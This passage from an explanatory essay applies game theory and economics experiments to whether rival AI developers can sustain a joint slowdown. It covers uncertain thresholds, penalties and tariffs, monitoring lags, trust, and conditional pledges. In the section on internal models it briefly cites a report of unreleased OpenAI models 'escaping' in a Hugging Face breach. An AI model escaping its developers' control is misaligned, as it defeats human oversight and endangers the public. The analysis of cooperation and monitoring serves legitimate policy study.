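| 150 | between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| between 100 and 200 | between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

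Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm, but groups did very badly when they didn't know the threshold for avoiding it. Only four of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold bought more than 100 chips, and even those four still faced at least an 80% chance of catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

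Players also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an unknown one, the average pledge was higher, at nearly 16 chips, but the average purchase was about eight, and roughly four in five players bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Players treated pledges as a way to get others to contribute.

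Players can cooperate without knowing the threshold exactly. By the same arithmetic, a player in the first experiment would still find the last €1 chip worth buying if the possible thresholds spanned fewer than about 16 chips instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found behaviour highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that players contribute more to avoid an uncertain threshold than they do when no threshold exists.

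If AI has such a threshold, nobody knows where it is. Developers disagree about how capable a system must be before its makers could lose control of it, and about how much safety work would prevent that. They could write a precise limit into an agreement, but a company that went slightly over it would probably not cause a catastrophe, so the limit would not be self-enforcing as the 150-chip threshold was. Research that narrowed down where the danger begins could help an agreement more than research showing that the danger is larger.

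The students played once, for small sums, with no prize to compete for, and could not respond when someone broke a pledge. Developers might be more reliable than the students because they interact repeatedly, or less reliable because they compete.

### Penalties for staying outside

A coalition can also grow if developers face a larger penalty for staying outside. With c = 1, a developer that leaves a group of four or five gains 0.6 as long as the others keep slowing down. Any penalty above 0.6 removes that gain. Grabisch and colleagues find in their own model that charging countries for leaving a treaty can make larger coalitions stable.

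Nordhaus studied penalties in climate policy by modelling a "climate club", whose members agree to a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joins at any of the carbon prices tested.

A tariff on outsiders can make joining better than staying out. Suppose the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out, because it would avoid the members' tariffs and collect its own from the remaining outsiders. At $25 a ton, clubs with a tariff of 3% or more achieve all the possible gains from cooperation.

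Clubs that set a higher carbon price attract fewer members. At a target of $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff does not persuade every region to join. At middling tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. Cutting emissions costs so much at $100 that most regions would rather face the tariff than join, and a tariff imposed by only a few members is a weak penalty.

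The same thing can happen in the five-developer example. Suppose that each member can impose a penalty of 0.18 on every outsider at no cost to itself. If four developers are already members, the fifth gets 1.6 − 0.72 = 0.88 by staying out and 1.0 by joining, so it joins. If only three are members, an outsider gets 0.66 by staying out and 0.6 by joining alone. The coalition stops at three unless both outsiders join together, a problem that minimum-participation clauses address. If the penalty from each member is 0.25, a coalition of three is enough to make the fourth developer join, and the fifth then joins too.

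Unlike abandoning the slowdown, penalties of this kind need not hurt the developers that impose them. In Nordhaus's model, members profit from the tariffs they impose, so they have no reason to relent. This assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and current trade law would have to change to allow such tariffs. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautions that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. However, Barrett and Dannenberg point out that trade restrictions worked in the Montreal Protocol, which used them to enforce limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

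Developers do not levy tariffs, so their coalition would need to control something else that outsiders want, or have the backing of a government that does. Developers might not all need to accept the same terms. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) extends Nordhaus's model by adding a second tier of countries that must match a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. First-tier members then set a higher carbon price, because raising it also raises the price the second tier must match. The stable first tier contains only the United States and the European Union, yet the arrangement cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would if each acted alone.

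## Detection and retaliation: when restraint survives over time

Whether a coalition holds depends on what its members would do if one of them left. Real developers would decide repeatedly whether to keep to the slowdown as they learned more about their rivals, and a developer that caught a rival cheating could resume racing. Whether that prospect deters defection depends on how soon the others would notice it and whether they could still catch up.

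In the two-developer game at the start, each developer earned 5 a round under joint restraint, 6 by defecting and 1 in a joint race. Compared with joint restraint, a defector facing a trigger strategy gained 1 a round until its rival noticed and lost 4 a round afterwards. Suppose the defector also builds a lead its rival can never close, and each unnoticed round adds 1 to its earnings in every later round of the race. After L unnoticed rounds, it earns 1 + L a round in the renewed race. If δ is again the weight on the next round, restraint holds when δᴸ × (5 − L) is at least 1.

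| Rounds before discovery | Weight needed, no lasting lead | Weight needed, lasting lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.67 | impossible |

After four rounds of undetected defection, the defector's payoff from the renewed race is 5, the same as it was under joint restraint. The threat of a race therefore does not deter defection, however patient the defector is.

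This example leaves out the danger that racing creates. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh include it and differ mainly in whether a firm that slows down can speed up again.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. The model has these parts:

- A firm's speed lies between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress.
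- The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- D is the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold (not the loss from a catastrophe, as in the earlier model).
- λ (lambda) is the hazard. It is zero at or below the threshold and positive above it, where it may rise with D. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
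- α (alpha) is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β (beta) is the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.
- r is the discount rate.

Pacing means advancing at speed g along the threshold, so firms that pace together keep improving their models and face no danger.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard, λ, is the same at every distance above the threshold. Each payoff below is a multiple of the firm's starting profit per unit of time. If two level firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so each gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1 but the hazard acts as extra discounting, so each gets 1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

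If each firm had to choose one speed for good, the model would produce three of the games described earlier, depending on the hazard:

| Hazard | Races alone (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Paces alone (S) | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | deadlock |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | prisoner's dilemma |
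| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | stag hunt |

The firms can respond to each other, however, and this changes the outcome in the middle rows. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- **Only racing**, if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Both firms earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing, so no threat can sustain restraint.
- **Racing or pacing**, if the hazard is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. Both would rather pace together, but each would race against a rival that always races.
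- **Only pacing**, if the hazard is above 1. A firm that was slightly ahead would then gain by easing off for a while even if its rival never did, so "always race" is no longer an equilibrium rule.

If the hazard rises with distance, the same limits apply to the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value.

In the middle region, a trigger strategy can sustain pacing. Both firms follow the threshold, and if either deviates, both race from then on. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. When firms see each other's progress immediately, a defector can never race alone, so a firm chooses between 0.4 from pacing and the payoff from a joint race. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is then possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a joint race, and that this holds for a much wider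 class of profit functions.

Patience matters less here than in the cartel condition, where the weight on the next round had to be at least 1 − 1/n. With a constant hazard, the limits of 0.5 and 1 do not depend on r. Under the "folk theorem" of standard repeated-game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain the best joint outcome. Heijnen and Dam (2018) found in *Catastrophe and Cooperation* that patience does not guarantee this for countries facing a climate catastrophe that would permanently change the game.

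Faster progress on safety helps by lowering both limits. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing then slows a firm by only a tenth. A hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed only racing, is now high enough to rule out "always race". In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research leads developers to speed up, which cancels some of the benefit. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also speed up when safety improves, but those that pace can go faster without adding danger.

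### Why a leader may wait

Firms seldom start with equal capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is on the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 units of capability behind. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the follower races at 1, so the follower catches up in 0.2 time units. The leader's profit stays constant during that time because its own progress raises profit exactly as fast as the follower's progress lowers it.

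The value of waiting depends on what the follower does next. If the leader waits and both firms then pace, the leader's total payoff is 0.370. If the leader never slows down, the follower races too and the leader gets 0.3448. Giving up the lead is therefore worthwhile, because it secures a permanently safe path.

Against a rival that always races, the same wait is worth only 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 from racing, so racing is the better choice. The leader gets a short period without danger, loses its lead, and ends up in the race anyway. This is a precise version of the developers' complaint that slowing alone achieves nothing. To choose waiting, a leader therefore needs some reason to think that the follower will stop racing once it has caught up.

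Racing is the follower's part in the cooperative arrangement here. If the follower slowed down too early, the leader would have to wait longer and might not wait at all. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a follower that kept racing undermined a slowdown. An observer of real companies might not be able to tell a follower that intends to slow down after catching up from one that intends to overtake.

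With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader waits for the follower to catch up only if the gap between them is below about 0.29 units of capability, and otherwise does better to keep racing. At that gap, the leader's profit is 2.4 times the follower's, and the follower needs 0.59 time units to catch up.

Firms also will not pause if they have gone too far beyond the threshold, because their existing models keep creating danger during a pause until safety catches up. At the same hazard of 0.9, two level firms pause only if the wait for safety to catch up is shorter than about 0.12 time units. Otherwise they race forever. An agreement that was possible at the threshold can therefore become impossible soon after firms pass it, even though the danger is at least as great.

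### How long a defection can stay hidden

Developers do not see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by assuming that a new model stays internal for a fixed monitoring lag, L. During that time, the rival cannot see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore race for L time units before its rival sees the first sign of it.

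The defector's payoff has two parts. Until discovery, it races while its rival paces. After discovery both race, but the defector keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, because two firms at full speed stay the same distance apart. With the example's parameters and a constant hazard, the total is

(1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L))/(1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)/(2 + λ).

Pacing holds as long as this is no more than 0.4. Solving for the longest lag gives

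L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.6, the expression in square brackets is 0.8 × 0.4 × 2.6 = 0.832. Its logarithm is −0.184, so the longest lag is 0.184/2.1 = 0.088. At a hazard of 0.9, the expression is 0.232, its logarithm is −1.461, and the longest lag is 1.461/2.4 = 0.609.

| Hazard | Defector's payoff if noticed at once | Defector's payoff if never noticed | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
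| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm gains nothing from racing even if its rival never notices, so pacing doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation. Below 1, the acceptable delay in detecting racing shrinks quickly as the hazard falls. A developer that thinks the hazard is moderate therefore needs to monitor its rivals much more closely than one that thinks it is severe.

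One time unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With these parameters, that gain multiplies its profit by e², or about 7.4, if its rival stands still. A firm values profit one time unit away at e⁻³, or about 5%, of the same profit today. If the unit were a year, the two lags would be about one month and seven months, but few companies discount next year's profit that heavily. More patient firms can tolerate longer lags. With r at 1.5, the longest lag they can tolerate is 0.21 at a hazard of 0.6 and 1.41 at a hazard of 0.9.

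Much of the defector's advantage comes from keeping its lead after its rival responds. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the defector is 0.30 units ahead when the rival responds, and its profit is about 36% higher than in a race between equals for as long as the race lasts. If the rival could close the gap, for example by copying the defector's methods after seeing its model, defection would be less profitable and restraint could survive a longer lag. Defection would be more profitable if the lead compounded because better models sped up research.

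A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two evenly matched firms that both expect a race will still race, however short the lag is, because neither can reduce the danger alone.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. They assume a firm cannot restart because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has, though a rival that continues will erode those earnings. The danger comes from development itself, so it lasts until every firm has stopped.

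A firm that has stopped cannot punish a rival that continues. It can only hope that the rival, which faces the same danger, will stop too.

If the firms see each other stop immediately, a firm that stops can reasonably expect its rival to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the most advanced firm stops somewhere between two points. The lower one is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. The upper one is where a firm would stop if it assumed at each moment that its rival would advance no further. At the upper point, more progress isn't worth the danger even to a firm whose rival has just stopped. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop as well.

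In one example, two firms divide a prize according to their technology, and a firm that is one unit ahead takes 73% of it. Each unit of a firm's own technology raises the prize it competes for by about 35%. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit. The two points come out at about 1.9 and 3.5 units of technology under the formulas. If the firms instead split the prize evenly at any level of technology, both would stop at 1.0. Competition over shares therefore pushes the technology well past the level the firms would otherwise choose, but not indefinitely.

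### Waiting for the other to stop

If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay as random. They illustrate it with a constant hazard of 1, an own-progress return of 0.5, a rival's effect of 0.25 and a discount rate of 0.1. Each firm would stop at once if it knew that the other had stopped. With an average delay of two time units, their formulas give these payoffs, in multiples of current profit:

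| Outcome for a firm | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Its rival stops now, and it continues until it finds out | 5.5 |
| It stops now, and its rival continues until it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| It stops now, and its rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping second (5.5) is better than stopping first (3.2), because the second firm keeps advancing while the first stands still. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. Both may keep going past the point where they would gladly have stopped together.

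How much damage this does depends on the average delay. If it is longer than 15 time units, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, and a race that ends in certain disaster is an equilibrium. If it is shorter, every equilibrium in this example ends in finite time. The limit of 15 is surprisingly long, since at a hazard of 1 a continuing race lasts only one time unit on average before disaster, and news delayed by 15 units on average has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. Stopping is still worth the risk at that delay because a safe outcome has more than eight times the value of a race.

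When detection is fast, the firms overshoot the upper stopping point by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay. With an average delay of 0.1, for instance, the firm that stops second gets 9.5 and the firm that stops first gets 8.9, so neither gains much by holding out.

### Rivals that may never stop

All these results assume that each firm knows its rival will respond sensibly to incentives. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that some firms never stop. They call such a firm "crazy", but a developer in a deadlock, which prefers a joint race to joint restraint, would behave the same way. Neither firm knows which kind its rival is. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

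The payoffs in the table determine how much trust a firm needs to stop on time. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop on the same date. If the rival never stops, a firm that does gets 0.7 instead of 1.2, a loss of about 0.44 before rounding. If the rival is willing to stop, stopping on time brings 10 and waiting for confirmation brings 5.5, so stopping on time gains about 4.5. The firm should stop on time if its trust in the rival is at least 0.44/(0.44 + 4.5), or about 9%.

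Without an agreed date, one firm has to stop first. If its rival is willing, this brings 3.2 instead of the 1.2 from racing forever, a gain of about 2.1. Stopping first therefore requires trust of at least 17%. With an average delay of two time units, there are three zones:

- With trust below 9%, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together on an agreed date, or both may race forever.
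- Above 17%, a permanent race between two willing firms becomes unlikely. With trust of 50%, its probability is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because a safe outcome is worth so much in the example. The percentages matter less than the order of the zones and the fact that agreeing on a date needs less trust than going first.

Faster detection changes the two thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for confirmation cheaper, so a firm has less reason to keep to an agreed date. Suppose that each firm has about 8% trust in the other:

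| Average delay, in time units | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| more than 2.3 | willing firms can stop together on an agreed date |
| between 0.56 and 2.3 | every firm races forever |
| less than 0.56 | a willing firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing |

Cutting the detection delay from three units to one would remove the only way to stop, but cutting it further would create another. If trust is below about 5%, no improvement in detection is enough.

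Better monitoring does harm only when trust is low and the delay remains substantial even after the improvement, so this isn't a general case against monitoring. But it does suggest that developers that distrust one another should be wary of partial transparency, which may mainly encourage each to wait and see.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The models make different assumptions about almost everything except the common disaster:

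| | Firms can change speed | Stopping is final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | depends on distance above a rising safety threshold | depends on the technology reached |
| Danger during a pause by everyone | continues until safety catches up | ends at once |
| What a rival cannot see | an acceleration | a stop |
| Response to a firm that keeps racing | renewed racing | none from a firm that has stopped |

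Some conclusions hold in both. If the danger is low compared with the profit from progress, firms keep racing however well they observe each other. If the danger is higher, self-interested firms can restrain themselves without a regulator, but they may also still race. If each firm knows that the other is willing to stop, faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain.

Other conclusions hold in only one of the models. When firms can vary their speed, two evenly matched firms can always end up racing because each expects the other to race, even if the detection lag is very short. When stopping is final, sufficiently fast detection eliminates the permanent race. The finding that faster detection can hurt comes from firms' doubts about whether a rival would ever stop, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does not include those doubts.

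The model with variable speeds is closer to what the developers are discussing, since a company that slowed down would keep its staff and chips and could speed up again. It could therefore punish a defector, but its own restraint would be less reassuring to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* leaves restarting to future work.

If firms observe each other immediately, the upper limit on how far the technology advances holds for any number of firms. The last firm still developing at that limit would stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Koh prove similar limits for any number of firms when each active firm adds danger and when danger persists after everyone has stopped. Their results on delay, trust and trigger strategies cover only two firms.

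More firms would probably make those results less favourable, since the danger would continue if even one rival never stopped. With the payoffs of the two-firm game, a firm that needs 17% trust in a single rival before it will stop first would need about 65% trust in each of four independent rivals. Nobody has worked out the full game for five firms with delayed observation.

### Models that rivals cannot see

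The monitoring lag for real developers depends on how long their best models stay internal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists internally deployed systems among the areas where public knowledge is most limited. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in that study's interviews, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

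The best recent evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that studies risks from AI, investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and published a report on 5 November 2026. The report described three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had finished training one in July, another in August or September and the third in September or October. The oldest had therefore stayed internal for more than three months, nearly as long as the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in November.

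METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include the internal models. A rival that watched only the public releases could have concluded that Anthropic's pace had not changed. Anthropic had no agreement to break, but this type of error makes hidden defection possible.

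If a time unit in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* were a year, a three-month lag would be 0.25 of a unit. Pacing could then survive at a hazard of 0.8 but not at 0.7, by the formula above. The true lag is probably longer, because a developer that defects starts racing before it has a finished model to hide.

The model also assumes that hidden systems create no danger before deployment. But the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach had never been available to the public, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. If the danger starts immediately, a defector risks a catastrophe before it earns anything from its lead, which makes defection less tempting. Accidents may also reveal a secret project sooner than a planned release would.

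Internal models can also make defection more tempting by speeding up the research that produces their successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public releases for this reason. Seeing a rival's newest model early would not reveal how much the rival was using it for research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models that do important work inside a company, which may also be sold to the public. A developer verifying a slowdown would need to know about both kinds.

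Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator, because this shortens the lag and makes pacing easier to sustain. But Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. Developers may therefore be least likely to disclose their progress voluntarily when they are most tempted to defect.

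## The logic of "we will if others do"

Most of the developers' leaders offer to slow down if their rivals do, and few offer to do so alone. This conditional pledge is a third strategy, alongside racing and slowing down regardless of what rivals do. Its effect depends on whether anyone can hold the pledger to it.

### Adding the pledge to the payoff table

Suppose first that a referee enforces pledges. A developer that has pledged must slow down if its rival slows down or has made the same pledge, and is otherwise free to race. In the first two-developer game, A's payoffs become:

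| | B slows down | B pledges | B races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **A pledges** | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **A races** | 6 | 1 | 1 |

If A and B both pledge, both slow down and get 5 each. If A pledges and B races, A gets 1, the same as if it had raced. Racing beats pledging only if B slows down unconditionally, and then only by 1. If B has pledged, A gets 4 less by racing than by pledging. A should therefore pledge unless it thinks B is more than four times as likely to slow down unconditionally as to pledge. A has little reason to think so, because B never does worse by pledging than by slowing down unconditionally.

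An enforceable pledge is also evidence to the other developers that the one making it is not in a deadlock. A developer in a deadlock prefers a joint race to joint restraint, so it would refuse to make such a pledge.

If no one enforces the pledge, it fails in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because A gets 6 by breaking it and 5 by keeping it. Over many rounds, an unenforced pledge amounts to announcing a trigger strategy, so it holds only if rivals would notice a breach in time to respond.

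In a stag hunt, an unenforced pledge may be enough. With a 20% risk of catastrophe and the payoffs used earlier, a developer whose rival has slowed down gets 0 by keeping its word and −10 by breaking it. But it is difficult to get the rival to believe the pledge beforehand, because a developer that intended to race would have reason to make the same one. It would get −10 if its rival slowed down and −18 if both raced.

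B needed 44% confidence in A before slowing down. Suppose B starts with 30%. If a willing developer would certainly pledge and an unwilling one would do so half the time, hearing the pledge raises B's confidence to 46%, which is just enough. If an unwilling developer would always pledge too, B's confidence stays at 30%. A pledge that unwilling developers are less likely to make, for instance because it lets inspectors in immediately, is therefore more persuasive than a statement to the press.

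### Two promises that both sides can keep by racing

Suppose A promises to slow down if B does, and B promises to slow down if A does. If both slow down, both have kept their promises. If both race, they have also kept them, because neither condition was met. The promises alone therefore don't determine which happens. The referee above avoided this problem by treating B's pledge, rather than B's slowdown, as enough to trigger A's slowdown.

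*The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) gives a general rule for resolving conditional pledges. Each participant states a number k, meaning "I will contribute if at least k of us do, including me". The rule then selects the largest group whose members' conditions are all met. If three developers each state three, their conditions are met whether all of them slow down or none do, and the rule selects all three.

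Developers could get the same result by settling three details in advance.

A conditional pledge works better with a start date. If each developer says "We will slow down once you have", both keep waiting. If they instead say "We will slow down on 1 March if both of us have signed by 1 February", each can check for the other's signature before it gives anything up. An agreed date also requires less trust than going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of firms that stop for good, the trust required is 9% rather than 17%.

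Conditional pledges also need to name the developers whose participation they require. Suppose A and B will each slow down if A, B and C all do, but C also requires D to slow down. If D refuses, C's condition fails, and then A's and B's fail too. Nobody slows down, although A, B and C were each willing to under certain conditions. If all four had published their lists, C could have seen that its demand for D was the obstacle and decided whether to drop it.

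Finally, they need a test of compliance that specifies what counts as slowing down, who measures it and by when. Otherwise, A could cap the size of its training runs while B cuts its research compute, and each could honestly say that the other has not slowed down.

A developer can also end the mutual waiting by pausing first. In part of their analysis, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm can benefit from pausing alone because its rival also has an incentive to avoid disaster. This works only if the rival fears disaster enough to respond.

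### Money back if too few join

Economists have mostly studied conditional promises as a way to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. In an assurance contract, people who sign up pay only if enough others do too.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with villagers who must build a dike to hold back a flood. A villager who works while too few others do wastes effort worth 100. If everyone works, each gets 900, but a villager who stays home while the others build gets 950. This prisoner's dilemma combines two separate problems, the fear of wasted effort and the temptation to free ride.

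If the mayor promises to start work only when enough volunteers have come, villagers no longer fear wasted effort, but one who stays at home still gets 950 if the others turn up. If the mayor instead requires everyone to volunteer, the dike is never built if a villager stays at home, and that villager gets 0 instead of 900. A pledge to slow down if "enough" rivals do resembles the mayor's first condition, and a pledge to slow down only if all of them do resembles the second.

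Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analyse a version in which people may offer any amount. The project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Suppose two neighbours each value a streetlight at 0.6, and it costs 1. Both offering nothing is a Nash equilibrium, since neither would pay the whole cost alone. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that the light won't be built unless both offer at least 0.4. An offer slightly above 0.4 could secure the light, and it is refunded if the light is not built. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that once people rule out senseless offers, even as mistakes, only efficient equilibria remain.

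Bagnoli and Lipman's proof assumes that everyone knows how much the others value the project. Developers don't know this about one another, and each has a reason to understate how much it wants a slowdown. Bagnoli and Lipman note that such uncertainty can lead people to contribute too little, although their result still holds when the uncertainty is small.

Their result also needs a sharp penalty for falling short. Suppose one light costs 1 and a second costs another 1.3, and each of two neighbours values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. The second is worth buying, since it adds 1.4 in value. But if they buy both, one neighbour must be paying at least 1.15, and that neighbour could withhold 1 and lose only the second light, worth 0.7 to it. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise money for one light at a time and stop if any round fails. Developers negotiating a deep slowdown have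 a similar problem if the agreement weakens only slightly when one of them does slightly less.

Even when the mayor's plan goes ahead only if everyone volunteers, "nobody volunteers" remains an equilibrium. If signing up has any downside, a villager who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too. Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Signing is then the best choice whatever the others do.

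In the five-developer example (a developer that slows down loses 1, and everyone, including that developer, gains 0.4), a contract that required all five to sign would bring each developer 1.0 if they all did. If some refused, the signers would get the bonus and the others would get nothing. Even a small bonus would make signing the better choice, and a sponsor that correctly judged the developers' interests would never have to pay it.

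Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Cason and Zubrickas found in a laboratory experiment that these contracts increase the provision of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says that later experiments with Cason and Zubrickas have also worked.

Private information weakens the contracts, however. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce, but the contract that is most profitable for the organiser fails half the time. A separate problem is that a developer in a deadlock might sign a contract it expected to fail, just to collect the bonus.

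### Conditions that participants choose themselves

The organiser of an assurance contract has to choose how many participants the contract needs, whereas under Reischmann's rule the participants' offers determine that number. One of Reischmann's worked cases happens to use the same numbers as the five-developer example, and it has Nash equilibria in which none, three, four or all five participants contribute.

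Reischmann then asks which outcomes last if people keep adjusting their offers and avoid any that others could exploit. Suppose four developers are slowing down, each on the condition that at least four do. If one leaves, the slowdown ends for all of them. If three of them soften their conditions to "at least three", nothing changes at first, but the fourth can now leave and raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.2. The other three are bound to carry on, and their payoffs drop from 0.6 to 0.2. Softer conditions can therefore weaken the agreement, and a developer should set its condition at the level of cooperation already reached.

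Reischmann's theory predicts that if enough of them follow this advice, at least three of the five will contribute. It doesn't predict that all five will, because going from three or four contributors to five would make someone worse off.

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested the rule on students in Heidelberg, who played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player could keep 10 points or invest them, and every investment paid 6 points to each player who valued the project. Some groups could make conditional offers, and others could only choose whether to invest. The table shows what share of the players who valued the project invested in the second half of the game.

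| | Conditional offers | No conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Each player has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and only they know | 81% | 53% |

Investment declined over time when players could not make conditional offers, as it usually does in such experiments. It rose when they could make these offers and knew one another's interests. When they could make the offers but did not know one another's interests, cooperation collapsed in some groups near the end, partly because players tried to free ride on an arrangement that would fail if they left. The published version, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), reports the same main result.

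A computer carried out the players' offers, so nobody could promise to invest and then keep the points. The experiment therefore supports enforced conditional pledges, but provides little evidence about pledges that depend on a company keeping its word.

Developers can also slow down by different amounts. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the rule to offers of the form "x units if the total reaches y". Suppose A and B each offer to cut research compute by 50% if the average cut among three developers is at least 40%, and by 20% if the average is at least 15%. C offers a cut of 20% if the average is at least 15%. The largest cuts that meet every condition are 50% for A and B and 20% for C, which average exactly 40%. If C offered only 10%, the average could not reach 40%, so A and B would drop to 20% each, and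 the slowdown would shrink but not end. C would cut 10 percentage points less, and its rivals would cut a combined 60 points less, which is the kind of sharp penalty that Bagnoli and Lipman's result requires.

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) suggest that countries could pass such offers as national laws, modelled on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Under that compact, American states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once states with a majority of electors have joined. In the paper's example, country A passes a law to match every two billion tonnes of worldwide carbon cuts with one of its own, up to ten. B, C and D then each offer eight if the world total reaches 30. The four laws together deliver 34 billion tonnes without a treaty. Without D's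 law, the total could reach at most 26, and the other offers would lapse.

In simulations by Heitzig and colleagues, learning programs that used the rule in a simple game did much better than programs that could not negotiate, but they didn't reach the equilibria that the theory predicts. Results in a more detailed climate model were inconclusive, and they also assumed full compliance.

### One commitment for everybody

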